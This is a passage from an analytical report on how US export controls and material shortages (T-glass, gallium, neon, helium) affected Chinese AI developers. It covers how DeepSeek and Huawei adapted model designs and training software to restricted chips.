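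The paper is surely right that hardware restrictions cannot prevent all progress, but its estimates from published research also lend some support to the other side. It credits the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, with savings of 20 to 50 times, and the mixture of experts with about 7 times. It classes both as improvements that need a lot of computing power. If the biggest gains appear only at large scale, developers without that much computing power may have trouble discovering them, even if they can copy them later. The models tested were too small to settle the question.

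### Evidence that they speed up substitution

Critics reply that Chinese developers learned to manage with less computing power because of the restrictions. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 hours. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with 30.84 million H100 hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had similar or lower scores. The elevenfold difference is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because Meta had released its model several months earlier and used a different architecture and different training data. Nobody knows how DeepSeek would have built V3 with as many H100s as it wanted, and a company with a smaller budget than Meta's would have cared about efficiency anyway.

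*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an experimental design. It compares how often developers on GitHub, a software-sharing site, copied language-model projects to work on them in the periods around major US policy events. Activity associated with China rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, and activity associated with the United States by 0.012. The difference was greatest around export controls that directly restricted computing power. The increase associated with China is small in absolute terms, about one additional copy of each project every seven weeks.

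Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, Chinese research shifted relative to American research towards compression, more efficient inference and other ways of saving computation. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, which set off a rush into language models everywhere. Comparing the two countries removes whatever affected them equally, but Chinese companies may have had a stronger reason to catch up cheaply. China's government was also promoting open-source software before the controls. Copying a project also doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations.

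Others point to the performance of the models themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The article argues against weakening AI regulation and uses the figure as evidence that technological leads do not last. The figure also predates the H20 restriction and the shortages of 2026. A small gap between the best models is compatible with a severe shortage of chips, since a developer can put its limited computing power into one flagship model and leave too little for experiments or for serving customers.

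The main argument for domestic hardware is historical. Del Sozzo and colleagues recall that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to stop the technology from spreading to America and continental Europe. They see little reason to expect the present gap to last either. But the spread took decades, and a government that wants a lead of a few years during rapid progress in AI might consider such a delay a success, so the disagreement is partly about time. The controls can reduce China's supply of computing power now while giving Huawei a protected market in which to improve, and the evidence so far fits both effects.

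China's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it values the second effect. When the United States offered a better chip than Huawei's, Chinese regulators held back most of the shipments. This also weakens the natural experiment, because part of the shortage has since been China's choice.

### What blurs the comparison

Most of the other complications make the controls look weaker than a complete cut-off would be. One is that companies had time to stock up. The December 2024 rule gave buyers until the end of the month to comply with some of its provisions. Chinese firms bought an estimated seven million HBM stacks from Samsung that month, enough for about 875,000 accelerators at eight stacks each. Huawei's production in the following year or two is therefore weak evidence of what it could make without imported memory.

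Renting chips abroad has the same effect. A model that a Chinese company trains in Malaysia counts as a Chinese achievement, but it isn't evidence that the company could have trained it on the chips available at home. If the November 2026 rule does close this route, the next few years will be a better test of what Chinese companies can do with those chips than the last few have been.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. BIS said it required licences for the five additional countries because chips could be diverted from them. Licensing also has gaps. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* relays a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved H200 buyer whose registered address showed no sign of activity and whose owners had ties to a restricted investment firm.

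Distillation complicates any comparison of models. A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, perhaps an American one, and so benefit from someone else's computation. This narrows the gap in test scores without narrowing the gap in chips.

State subsidy is the hardest of these factors to account for, because it may be a result of the controls as well as a separate cause. Jin and colleagues note that China's 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans, which both predate the October 2022 controls, made technological self-reliance a national priority. Beijing would have paid for a domestic chip industry anyway, though perhaps not such a large one. The share of Huawei's output that can be attributed to the controls depends on how much Beijing would have spent without them.

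## Model designs fitted to restricted chips: what developers' papers show

Nvidia's H800 and H100 differ little except in the speed of their links to other chips, so a design that saves memory or arithmetic on one would save about as much on the other. Readers can use this to check developers' accounts of their own choices. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* how the hardware influenced the model.

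The controls also affected how many chips DeepSeek had. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues at the company write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over two thousand. A shortage of chips is a reason to economise on everything, so its influence on a design is much harder to trace than that of a slow link.

### Working around the slower link

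DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on servers, or nodes, with eight H800 GPUs each. The GPUs in a node exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, while a slower InfiniBand network joins the nodes. The H800 has an NVLink bandwidth of 400 gigabytes a second, reduced from the H100's 900. These figures count both directions, so an H800 can send 200 gigabytes a second to other GPUs in its node, or about 160 in practice. Over InfiniBand it can send 50, or about 40 in practice.

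DeepSeek's most direct response was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer among several GPUs, which must combine their partial results before the model can continue. Repeating this exchange in layer after layer was too slow on the reduced NVLink, so DeepSeek gave whole layers and whole experts to different GPUs instead. It still uses tensor parallelism selectively when serving the model, because splitting a layer can shorten the wait for each token.

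Spreading the experts over many GPUs adds traffic between them. In each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers, a small part of the model called the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 64 GPUs in eight nodes each hold four experts. If a token's eight experts are in eight different nodes, the token has to be sent over InfiniBand eight times. If several of them share a node, the token can be sent to that node once and copied to the other GPUs there over NVLink.

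DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to experts in at most four nodes for any one token, which halves the InfiniBand traffic in the worst case. If the router would otherwise choose experts at random, a token would reach about 5.3 nodes on average, so the typical saving is closer to a quarter. The drawback is that the router may have to skip a suitable expert because it is in a fifth node.

The engineers also overlapped much of the remaining communication with computation. They split each batch in two, so that the chips can process one half while sending the other half's tokens. This works well as long as the two activities take similar amounts of time. But during training, up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks were handling communication instead of doing the model's arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to add dedicated hardware for handling communication.

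FP8, an eight-bit number format, speeds up arithmetic and reduces memory use as well as communication. A number in FP8 takes half the space of one in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, but rounding errors can spoil training. DeepSeek reduced these errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that a large value in one block does not cause small values in other blocks to round to zero. It also added up intermediate results at higher precision than the chip does by itself. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy relative to BF16 stayed below 0.25 percent.

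DeepSeek also tested a number format that stored values as logarithms and was more accurate than FP8 at the same size. It dropped the format because converting to and from it would have added 50 to 100 percent overhead. The GPU computed logarithms too slowly and had too little working space for the conversion. The H100 has the same limits, so the export rules did not cause this decision.

### The memory that a conversation needs

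A language model's attention mechanism uses information from earlier tokens through many parallel units called heads. In the original design, each head stores its own results in the KV cache. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the results of all heads into one short list of numbers, using a compression learned during training. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or 70.272 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number.

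Zhao and colleagues compare this with two models in which groups of heads share their stored results, a more common way to shrink the cache. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, their figures imply:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Conversations that fit in 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 328 KB | 32.8 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 516 KB | 51.6 GB | 1 |

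The last column assumes 80 gigabytes set aside for the cache alone. A smaller cache also takes less time to read. At the illustrative 4,000 gigabytes a second used earlier, reading the cache once takes 1.8 milliseconds for V3 and 12.9 for Llama.

This saving does not appear to be a response to the export controls. The H800 has as much memory as the H100, and DeepSeek had already used MLA in its previous model, V2, which came out before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. Alibaba, a Chinese company under the same export rules, used a cache almost five times the size of V3's. Zhao and colleagues give a more general reason for the saving: the memory needs of language models have been growing by more than 1,000 percent a year, and the capacity of fast memory by less than 50 percent.

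### A speed limit set by the network

The paper also contains a calculation of how fast a model like V3 could answer if communication were the only limit. Suppose that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, the eight that the router picks and one that every token uses. The numbers take one byte each on the way to the expert and two on the way back. Over InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes:

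$$\frac{(1+2) \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{50 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes/s}} \approx 121 \text{ microseconds}$$

Two half-batches take turns, each needing at least 121 microseconds, so a layer takes at least 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers that is at least 14.8 milliseconds per token, so each user gets at most 67 tokens a second.

Nvidia's newer GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. At that speed, the same transfer takes 6.7 microseconds, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this figure. Both results assume that computation never takes longer than communication, but in practice attention over a long conversation often takes the most time. V3 can also generate more than one token per step, because it predicts the token after the next one and checks that prediction later. The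 prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

The eighteenfold gap comes from a newer kind of machine, in which 72 GPUs, rather than eight, share fast links. The calculation behind the limit of 67 uses InfiniBand's speed of 50 gigabytes a second, not the speed of the H800's reduced NVLink, so a cluster of H100s on the same network would have the same limit. The controls matter here because they keep Chinese companies from buying the newer machine, and their effect would be the same if the H800 had kept its full NVLink.

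### Huawei's search for a model that suits Ascend

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team searched for the model design that would run best on the company's own chips. Training a model of this size even once is expensive, so the team built a simulator that estimates how fast a given design would run on a cluster of Ascend 910B chips. In two checks against real training, the simulated times were about 10 percent too short.

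The team first trained small models to settle the basic structure. Going from 64 or 128 experts to 256 clearly improved the results, but going to 512 added little. The team then simulated around 10,000 configurations, each with roughly 700 billion total parameters, varying features such as the number of layers, the number of experts and the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). The selected configuration has 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 718 billion parameters.

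DeepSeek-V3 also has 61 layers, with a width of 7,168. That combination was among Huawei's eight best candidates, and the design Huawei chose is 7 percent wider. The Pangu team explains that Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their memory and link bandwidth, and that widening a model adds more arithmetic than data movement. In the simulations, narrower versions of otherwise similar designs ran 4 to 25 percent slower. A 66-layer design also trained almost 15 percent more slowly than the 61-layer design of the same width.

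So a different chip changed the architecture very little, although the search may have left little room for change. V3's design was already public, and all eight finalists use MLA with 128 heads, pick eight experts per token and add one shared expert, as V3 does. The team also chose among the finalists by speed, and does not report training the others to compare their answers. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek's design runs well on Ascend, but weaker evidence that engineers who had never seen V3 would have arrived at the same design.

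Most of Huawei's improvement came from software. The baseline system ran on about 4,000 chips, used 18.9 percent of their theoretical arithmetic capacity and processed 0.61 million tokens a second. The improved system ran on about 6,000 chips, used 30.0 percent and processed 1.46 million tokens a second, so each chip did about 1.6 times as much useful work. The team separated traffic within a node from traffic between nodes, overlapped both with computation, and moved data to the host computer's memory when the accelerator ran short of its own. It also shifted experts between chips to even out the load.

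Some of these methods closely resemble DeepSeek's, but eight-way tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek had avoided, performed best in Huawei's simulator. Limited bandwidth therefore does not always rule the technique out, and the choice depends on the rest of the machine. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 39 to 44 percent for V3, depending on how the attention calculations are counted. They measured it against the H800's 16-bit peak, although much of V3's computation used the faster FP8 format, so the real gap between the two chips is probably smaller.

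### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek dropped the four-node limit in its next major model and redesigned the division of work among chips to keep training efficient, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek would probably have kept the limit if it were a good idea on any hardware, so the change is what one would expect if a constraint had eased. But the report does not appear to name the chips that trained V4, so the reason could be a faster network or better software on the same network.

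The outer shape of the model hardly changed:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,680 | 7,168 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 718 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | not compared here | 49 billion |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 6 |

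DeepSeek took the general ways of saving memory further in V4-Pro. Most of the model's layers alternate between two ways of compressing the KV cache. One merges every four tokens into a single entry and then reads only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens and reads all the entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text usually matters most. For a conversation of a million tokens, the cache takes a tenth of the space that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed and about 2 percent of what a common design with shared heads would need, or about 5 gigabytes across 61 layers. V4-Pro can therefore hold a million tokens in less memory than V3 used for 100,000.

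The team's stated reason is that models now reason at length and work through long tasks, and ordinary attention requires too much computation at such lengths. Any developer has this problem, and any developer would also have reason to store the experts in a four-bit format. On present hardware the arithmetic is no faster than with FP8, but the experts take up half the memory, and the accelerator can read them more quickly.

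The V4 team also worked out how fast a link has to be. Let h be the model's width and d the width inside each expert, which is 3,072 in V4-Pro. Sending a token to one expert and back moves 3h bytes and gives the expert 6hd operations to do:

$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144 \text{ operations per byte}$$

If a chip does no more than 6,144 operations in the time its link carries one byte, communication can finish while the chip is still computing. Once the link is fast enough for this, more bandwidth brings little benefit, so the team advises chip makers not to keep adding it past that point.

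This formula gives a rough estimate of how much the H800's slower NVLink mattered. At its 8-bit peak of nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second, the chip would need about 320 gigabytes a second to run V4-Pro without waiting for data. The H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second over NVLink. The H800 can send only 200, enough for about 60 percent of the peak, but real workloads rarely run much above that. InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes a second, supports only about 300 trillion operations a second, so it would limit an H100 as much as an H800 when experts are spread over many nodes.

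A smaller model also needs less communication. V4-Flash has 43 layers, a width of 4,096 and seven experts per token, including the shared one. By the 2025 calculation, its limit is 211 tokens a second on the same InfiniBand network, compared with 67 for V3. DeepSeek could thus triple the limit without new hardware, but with some loss of factual knowledge. On one test of such knowledge, V4-Flash scored 34 percent, compared with 58 for V4-Pro.

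### Running the same models on Chinese chips

Developers have mostly changed software rather than architecture to move DeepSeek's models from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, which suggests that the models were not closely fitted to Nvidia's chips. The V4 team tested its method of overlapping communication with computation on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascends, and found that it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version. According to TrendForce, several Chinese chip makers had V4 running on the day of its release.

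Intern Lumina U2, a model for understanding and generating images, went further because its developers trained and served it entirely on Ascend chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes how they had to adapt code written for GPUs by changing its basic operations, the optimised routines that combine several operations, and its use of memory. They rebuilt the routine for the model's 256 experts because the GPU version relied on software for other hardware. The Ascend inference code uses the trained weights unchanged.

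This work is still a burden. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend, describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, as a separate and fast-changing code base. It supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and the supported features vary by version. A developer may therefore avoid an unusual design because nobody has written efficient Ascend code for it, a reason that papers about finished models would rarely record.

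Training on Chinese chips has advanced more slowly. When V4 came out, the South China Morning Post reported that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. In June 2026, a team led by Huawei claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, traces the claim to the Shenzhen government. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens, and usually takes much less computation than the original training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chip makers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

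By the end of the year, Ascend chips were serving DeepSeek's customers on a large scale. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December the company published the code that runs V4.1 Flash on them. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* gives DeepSeek's own figures for the Ascend 950DT. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the typical answer began after 0.28 seconds and continued at 138 tokens a second. The service is fast, but DeepSeek published no matching figures for Nvidia chips, so we can't tell from this which chip is better. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the code also supports recent Nvidia GPUs.

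DeepSeek V4.1 may fit Huawei's Ascend chips more closely than earlier DeepSeek models did. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950 for reading prompts and another for generating answers, and V4.1 Flash separates the same two stages. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) infers that DeepSeek and Huawei designed the model and the chip to match. But Zhao and colleagues described the same separation in 2025, when DeepSeek was serving V3, so at least that feature did not come from the new Ascend chips.

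DeepSeek's chip shortage is easier to see in its service than in its model. When it launched V4, it had too few chips to run the model on and warned customers that throughput would be limited until the second half of 2026, when Huawei's Ascend 950 was due. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips.

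### Which choices the restrictions explain

If the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth caused a design choice, that choice should reduce NVLink traffic, and developers using chips with full NVLink bandwidth should have had less reason to make it.

| Choice in DeepSeek-V3 | What it mainly saves | Did the H800 have less of it than the H100? | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | NVLink traffic | Yes | Huawei used tensor parallelism on Ascend |
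| Experts in at most four nodes | InfiniBand traffic | No | DeepSeek-V4 dropped the limit |
| Overlapped communication | Time spent waiting for either link | Only for NVLink | Huawei used it on Ascend |
| FP8 | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | Only for NVLink traffic | Nvidia already supported it |
| Compressed attention | Memory | No | Google proposed a shared cache in 2019 |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No | Google published GShard in 2020 |

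Only the first choice depends mainly on the cut in NVLink bandwidth, and it concerns how DeepSeek divided the training work, not the design of the finished model. The four-node limit is part of the model's design, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a response to the H800. The limit takes advantage of NVLink being faster than InfiniBand. NVLink is 4 times as fast on the H800 and 9 times as fast on the H100, so an H100 cluster would have had even more spare NVLink capacity for the same technique.

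Another of DeepSeek's explanations is doubtful for a similar reason. Its engineers write that each node has eight InfiniBand cards to compensate for the reduced NVLink, but Nvidia's standard H100 server also has eight. The engineers may well have valued the cards more because of the cut, but an ordinary choice can easily look like an adaptation when engineers explain it afterwards in a paper about designing models around hardware.

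Developers with free access to Nvidia's chips have made many of the same choices. The French company Mistral released a mixture of experts in December 2023, a year before DeepSeek's V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 used all its parameters for every token, but the company switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 combine a mixture of experts with four-bit expert weights, which DeepSeek adopted only in V4. DeepSeek's success probably encouraged some of the later developers to switch, but Google and Mistral had adopted the design without that encouragement. Alibaba faced the controls and still did not use a mixture of experts in Qwen-2.5 72B, which used every parameter for every token.

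The limit on the number of chips is more likely to have affected V3's design. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a model like Llama 3.1 405B needs 9.8 times as much computation per token. At the same efficiency, training such a model on the same amount of text would have taken DeepSeek's cluster about a year and a half. A company with eight times as many GPUs could have finished in ten weeks. A mixture of experts would save that company money, but it may have been the only way for DeepSeek to train a competitive model in a reasonable time.

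DeepSeek's experiments do not settle this. The company tested each technique on small models, then combined them in a single full-sized run, because repeating that run without one of them would have cost too much. Such a comparison might also give different results on 2,000 GPUs than on 20,000.

DeepSeek's next models could provide a better test. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on Chinese chips is one of the company's biggest bets, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*, which cites The Information. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on the Ascend 950 from the start, according to ixbt.com's *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The training version of that chip has a 2,000-gigabyte-a-second link. Even if this figure counts both directions, V4's formula implies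 that the link could support about 6,000 trillion operations a second, more than three times the peak that Huawei claims for the chip's sister version. A model designed for the training chip would therefore have much more reason to reduce arithmetic than communication.

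## What happened when material supplies were cut or ran short

DeepSeek could plan its training around a slower link because it still had chips to train on. A chip factory that runs out of an essential gas, or a substrate maker that runs out of glass cloth, has far fewer ways to adapt. Since 2019, war, weather, trade disputes and rising demand have each interrupted the supply of at least one material that chipmakers depend on. These interruptions caused delays and price rises, but none is known to have led a company to redesign an AI chip.

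### T-glass

The T-glass shortage is unusual because it arose from demand rather than a cut in supply. Nittobo makes about 90 percent of the cloth, and since about 2024 customers have wanted more than it can weave. Tom's Hardware reports that prices have risen by 20 to 30 percent. The delivery time for copper-clad laminate, the sheets of resin, cloth and copper foil used in substrates and circuit boards, has gone from 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20. According to an analyst at the brokerage Yuanta, suppliers have stopped giving delivery times. Buyers evidently cannot get enough cloth at the current price, so the limited supply affects them more than the price increase does.

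The sums are small by the AI industry's standards. Bank of America puts the 2025 sales of Nittobo's electronic materials business at 40.9 billion yen, or 266 million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers spent 52 billion dollars on components that year. Even if they had bought everything the business made, those purchases would have been about 0.5 percent of their component costs, and a 30 percent price rise would have added only about 0.15 percent to those costs.

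No one knows how many accelerators went unbuilt because of the shortage. In August 2026, executives at large Japanese laminate makers told investors that the lack of glass cloth might slow their sales growth somewhat, according to the business magazine Toyo Keizai. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company has secured all the parts it needs. Both statements may be true, since a buyer with Nvidia's money can get enough cloth even when other buyers run short.

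Apple, which was using Nittobo's best cloth years before the AI boom, is one of the buyers under pressure. In autumn 2025 it stationed staff at Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which makes substrate materials from the cloth, and asked Japanese officials for help, according to MacRumors. Its attempts to qualify Chinese weavers have gone slowly, and it does not expect a lower grade of cloth to help much with products due in 2026.

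E-glass is a cheap, lower-grade cloth for simpler chips, but it expands more when heated. If a substrate 100 millimetres across expands by one millionth more per degree than the silicon on top of it, heating both by 200 degrees during assembly makes the substrate grow 0.02 millimetres more than the silicon. Each further millionth adds the same amount. Solder joins the two together, so the difference bends the package and strains the joints.

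The cloth also affects how electrical signals travel through the substrate. Changing it therefore means a new laminate, substrate and package, and the company responsible for each has to test its product again. Some of these tests heat and cool samples many times to simulate years of use, because a weak joint may work perfectly at first. A chip designer has little reason to hurry the testing, since it would be risking an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars on a few dollars' worth of cloth.

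New supply is coming slowly. Nittobo is tripling capacity at its plant in Fukushima, but the extra cloth won't reach the market until mid-2027. It is also doubling yarn production in Taiwan and has hired a competitor, Nanya Plastics, to weave about 20 percent of its cloth by 2027. The Nanya arrangement increases output but doesn't give buyers a second source, because Nittobo still controls the glass. Several Taiwanese and Chinese firms are trying to make comparable cloth, but too much of it is defective. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) describes low-expansion cloth as one of the two products in shortest supply.

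The plan Li reports would raise capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, or about 38 percent growth a year. Larger packages will use some of the added cloth. The silicon area of Nvidia's packages roughly doubled between the Hopper and Blackwell generations, from 814 to 1,700 square millimetres. If the cloth in each package also doubled by 2029, 3.6 times the cloth would be enough for only 1.8 times as many packages.

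Designers have so far responded by using more T-glass, doubling the amount in the substrate's core to keep larger packages flat. The theory predicts that they would use less of a scarce input, unless T-glass is worth more in one large package than in several small ones. Nvidia did abandon the large four-die version of Rubin Ultra, but the reported reasons were manufacturing difficulties, including warping, and did not include a shortage of T-glass.

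### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the leading producer of germanium. In mid-2023 it began requiring export licences for both metals, and in December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. Diario Libre's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026) describes the ban as a response to American restrictions on China's chip industry.

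China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States caused shortages there, and some companies had their shipments sent through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). A ban on sales to one country is hard to enforce when buyers elsewhere can resell the metal. China suspended the ban on 9 November 2025, after about eleven months, as part of a trade truce.

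That suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but three days earlier China extended it to 27 January 2027. As of December 2026, American companies can therefore buy the metals for civilian use if the Chinese exporter obtains a licence. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to American military users still applies. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has kept the whole licensing system in place, and that the extension lasts only about as long as the current tariff deal.

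Even a complete ban on gallium and germanium would mainly affect AI indirectly, because logic dies are made of silicon, with a little germanium added to some transistors. Gallium matters chiefly in the equipment around the accelerator. Gallium nitride transistors convert electricity efficiently in server power supplies, and some of the lasers that send data through optical cables contain gallium arsenide. Germanium is also used in the glass of optical fibres. Accelerators need power and network connections, so a shortage of these parts could still delay a data centre.

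Engineers have more ways around a lack of gallium than around a lack of T-glass. A power supply can use ordinary silicon transistors if the operator accepts more wasted heat, and copper cables can replace optical ones over short distances. These substitutions would change the server but not the chip. There is no sign that the 2024 ban forced anyone to make them, though a power-supply maker that switched to silicon would have been unlikely to announce it.

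The rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and polishing powders, are also only indirectly connected to the logic die. China placed export controls on seven of them in April 2025 and extended the controls that October, but the October rules are suspended until 10 January 2027. The April controls seem to have stayed in force, since the Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025) lists only the October measures as suspended.

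According to The Straits Times, China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. If so, the controls achieved their purpose without stopping a chip factory. A government that gives in to such a threat may prevent the shortage that would have shown how much damage the threat could do.

### Japan's licences, Ukraine's neon and North Carolina's quartz

In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences for sales of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning wafers, light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits, and a plastic film for displays. Japanese companies dominated all three markets. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running, although many people had expected them to run out of materials within months. Japan approved some shipments within weeks, and the two companies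 drew on their stocks and bought from other sources. South Korean firms also began to supply more of the hydrogen fluoride. Japan withdrew the requirement in 2023.

The neon shortage began in 2022, when Russia's invasion closed the Ukrainian plants that purified much of the neon used in chipmaking. Neon fills the lasers of the older lithography machines, which print most of the layers even on an advanced chip. Prices rose steeply, but chipmakers had stocks and other producers expanded output. After an earlier price spike, which followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, laser manufacturers had also developed ways to use less neon and to recycle it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, the 2022 shortage led South Korea to diversify its supply and to begin producing such gases at home.

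Hurricane Helene caused the shortest interruption. In late September 2024 it flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina that supplies most of the world's purest natural quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz into crucibles, the pots in which wafer makers melt silicon before slicing it into wafers. The town's two mining companies began to restart production within weeks, while crucible and wafer makers still had material in stock.

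In all three cases the material was a consumable, and little or none of it ends up in the finished logic die. Companies changed where they bought it or how much of it a machine used, and none of them had to change the chip.

### Helium in 2026

The helium shortage is a harder test because it has removed a large part of world supply and has lasted nine months. Chipmakers use helium, a by-product of natural gas, to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. On 2 March 2026, after Iranian drone attacks, Qatar stopped production at its Ras Laffan gas complex, and two days later it suspended its contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that further strikes did damage that will reduce Qatar's annual helium exports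 by 14 percent for years. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also prevented Qatar from shipping the helium it had.

Asian chipmakers looked badly exposed. Taiwan had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea had bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, warned in early March that an outage of more than about two weeks might force gas distributors to move their refrigerated equipment and approve new suppliers, which could take months.

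Estimates of the rise in helium prices vary. In March, Gas Processing News' *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* (2026) quoted an analyst who said spot prices, which are for immediate delivery, had risen about 50 percent. By autumn they had tripled, according to a former Air Liquide executive cited in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. Most helium is sold under long-term contracts, so many buyers paid much less than the spot price. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

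The large chipmakers say they lost no output. Petroni and Orru report in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that in June TSMC expected no significant impact and that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had not needed to change their operations. These companies have an interest in reassuring customers and investors, but a factory shutdown would be hard to hide. In November a chemist said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she knew of no plant that had closed.

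Smaller firms had more trouble. In March, a sales executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of chip equipment components, said that tight helium supply was already affecting production at his company and others, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, buys from three suppliers, one of which limited deliveries. Some of the loss may have fallen on companies whose problems get little attention.

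Buyers' ability to pay explains much of the difference. Chip companies use roughly 48 million cubic metres of helium a year, about a quarter of the world's supply. Without Qatar, the world still produced about 127 million. Petroni and Orru, citing an analyst at Moody's, explain that chipmakers could outbid nearly everyone else for helium because it is a very small part of their costs. Chip factories had no substitute for helium, but their higher bids could force users outside the industry to go without it. AI firms got their advanced logic wafers in the same way, by outbidding phone makers.

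Suppliers also had a great deal of helium in storage. Liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its transport containers, so factories can't stockpile it for long. Gas companies instead store helium in underground salt caverns. Linde opened one in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres), enough when full to supply the chip industry for nearly two years.

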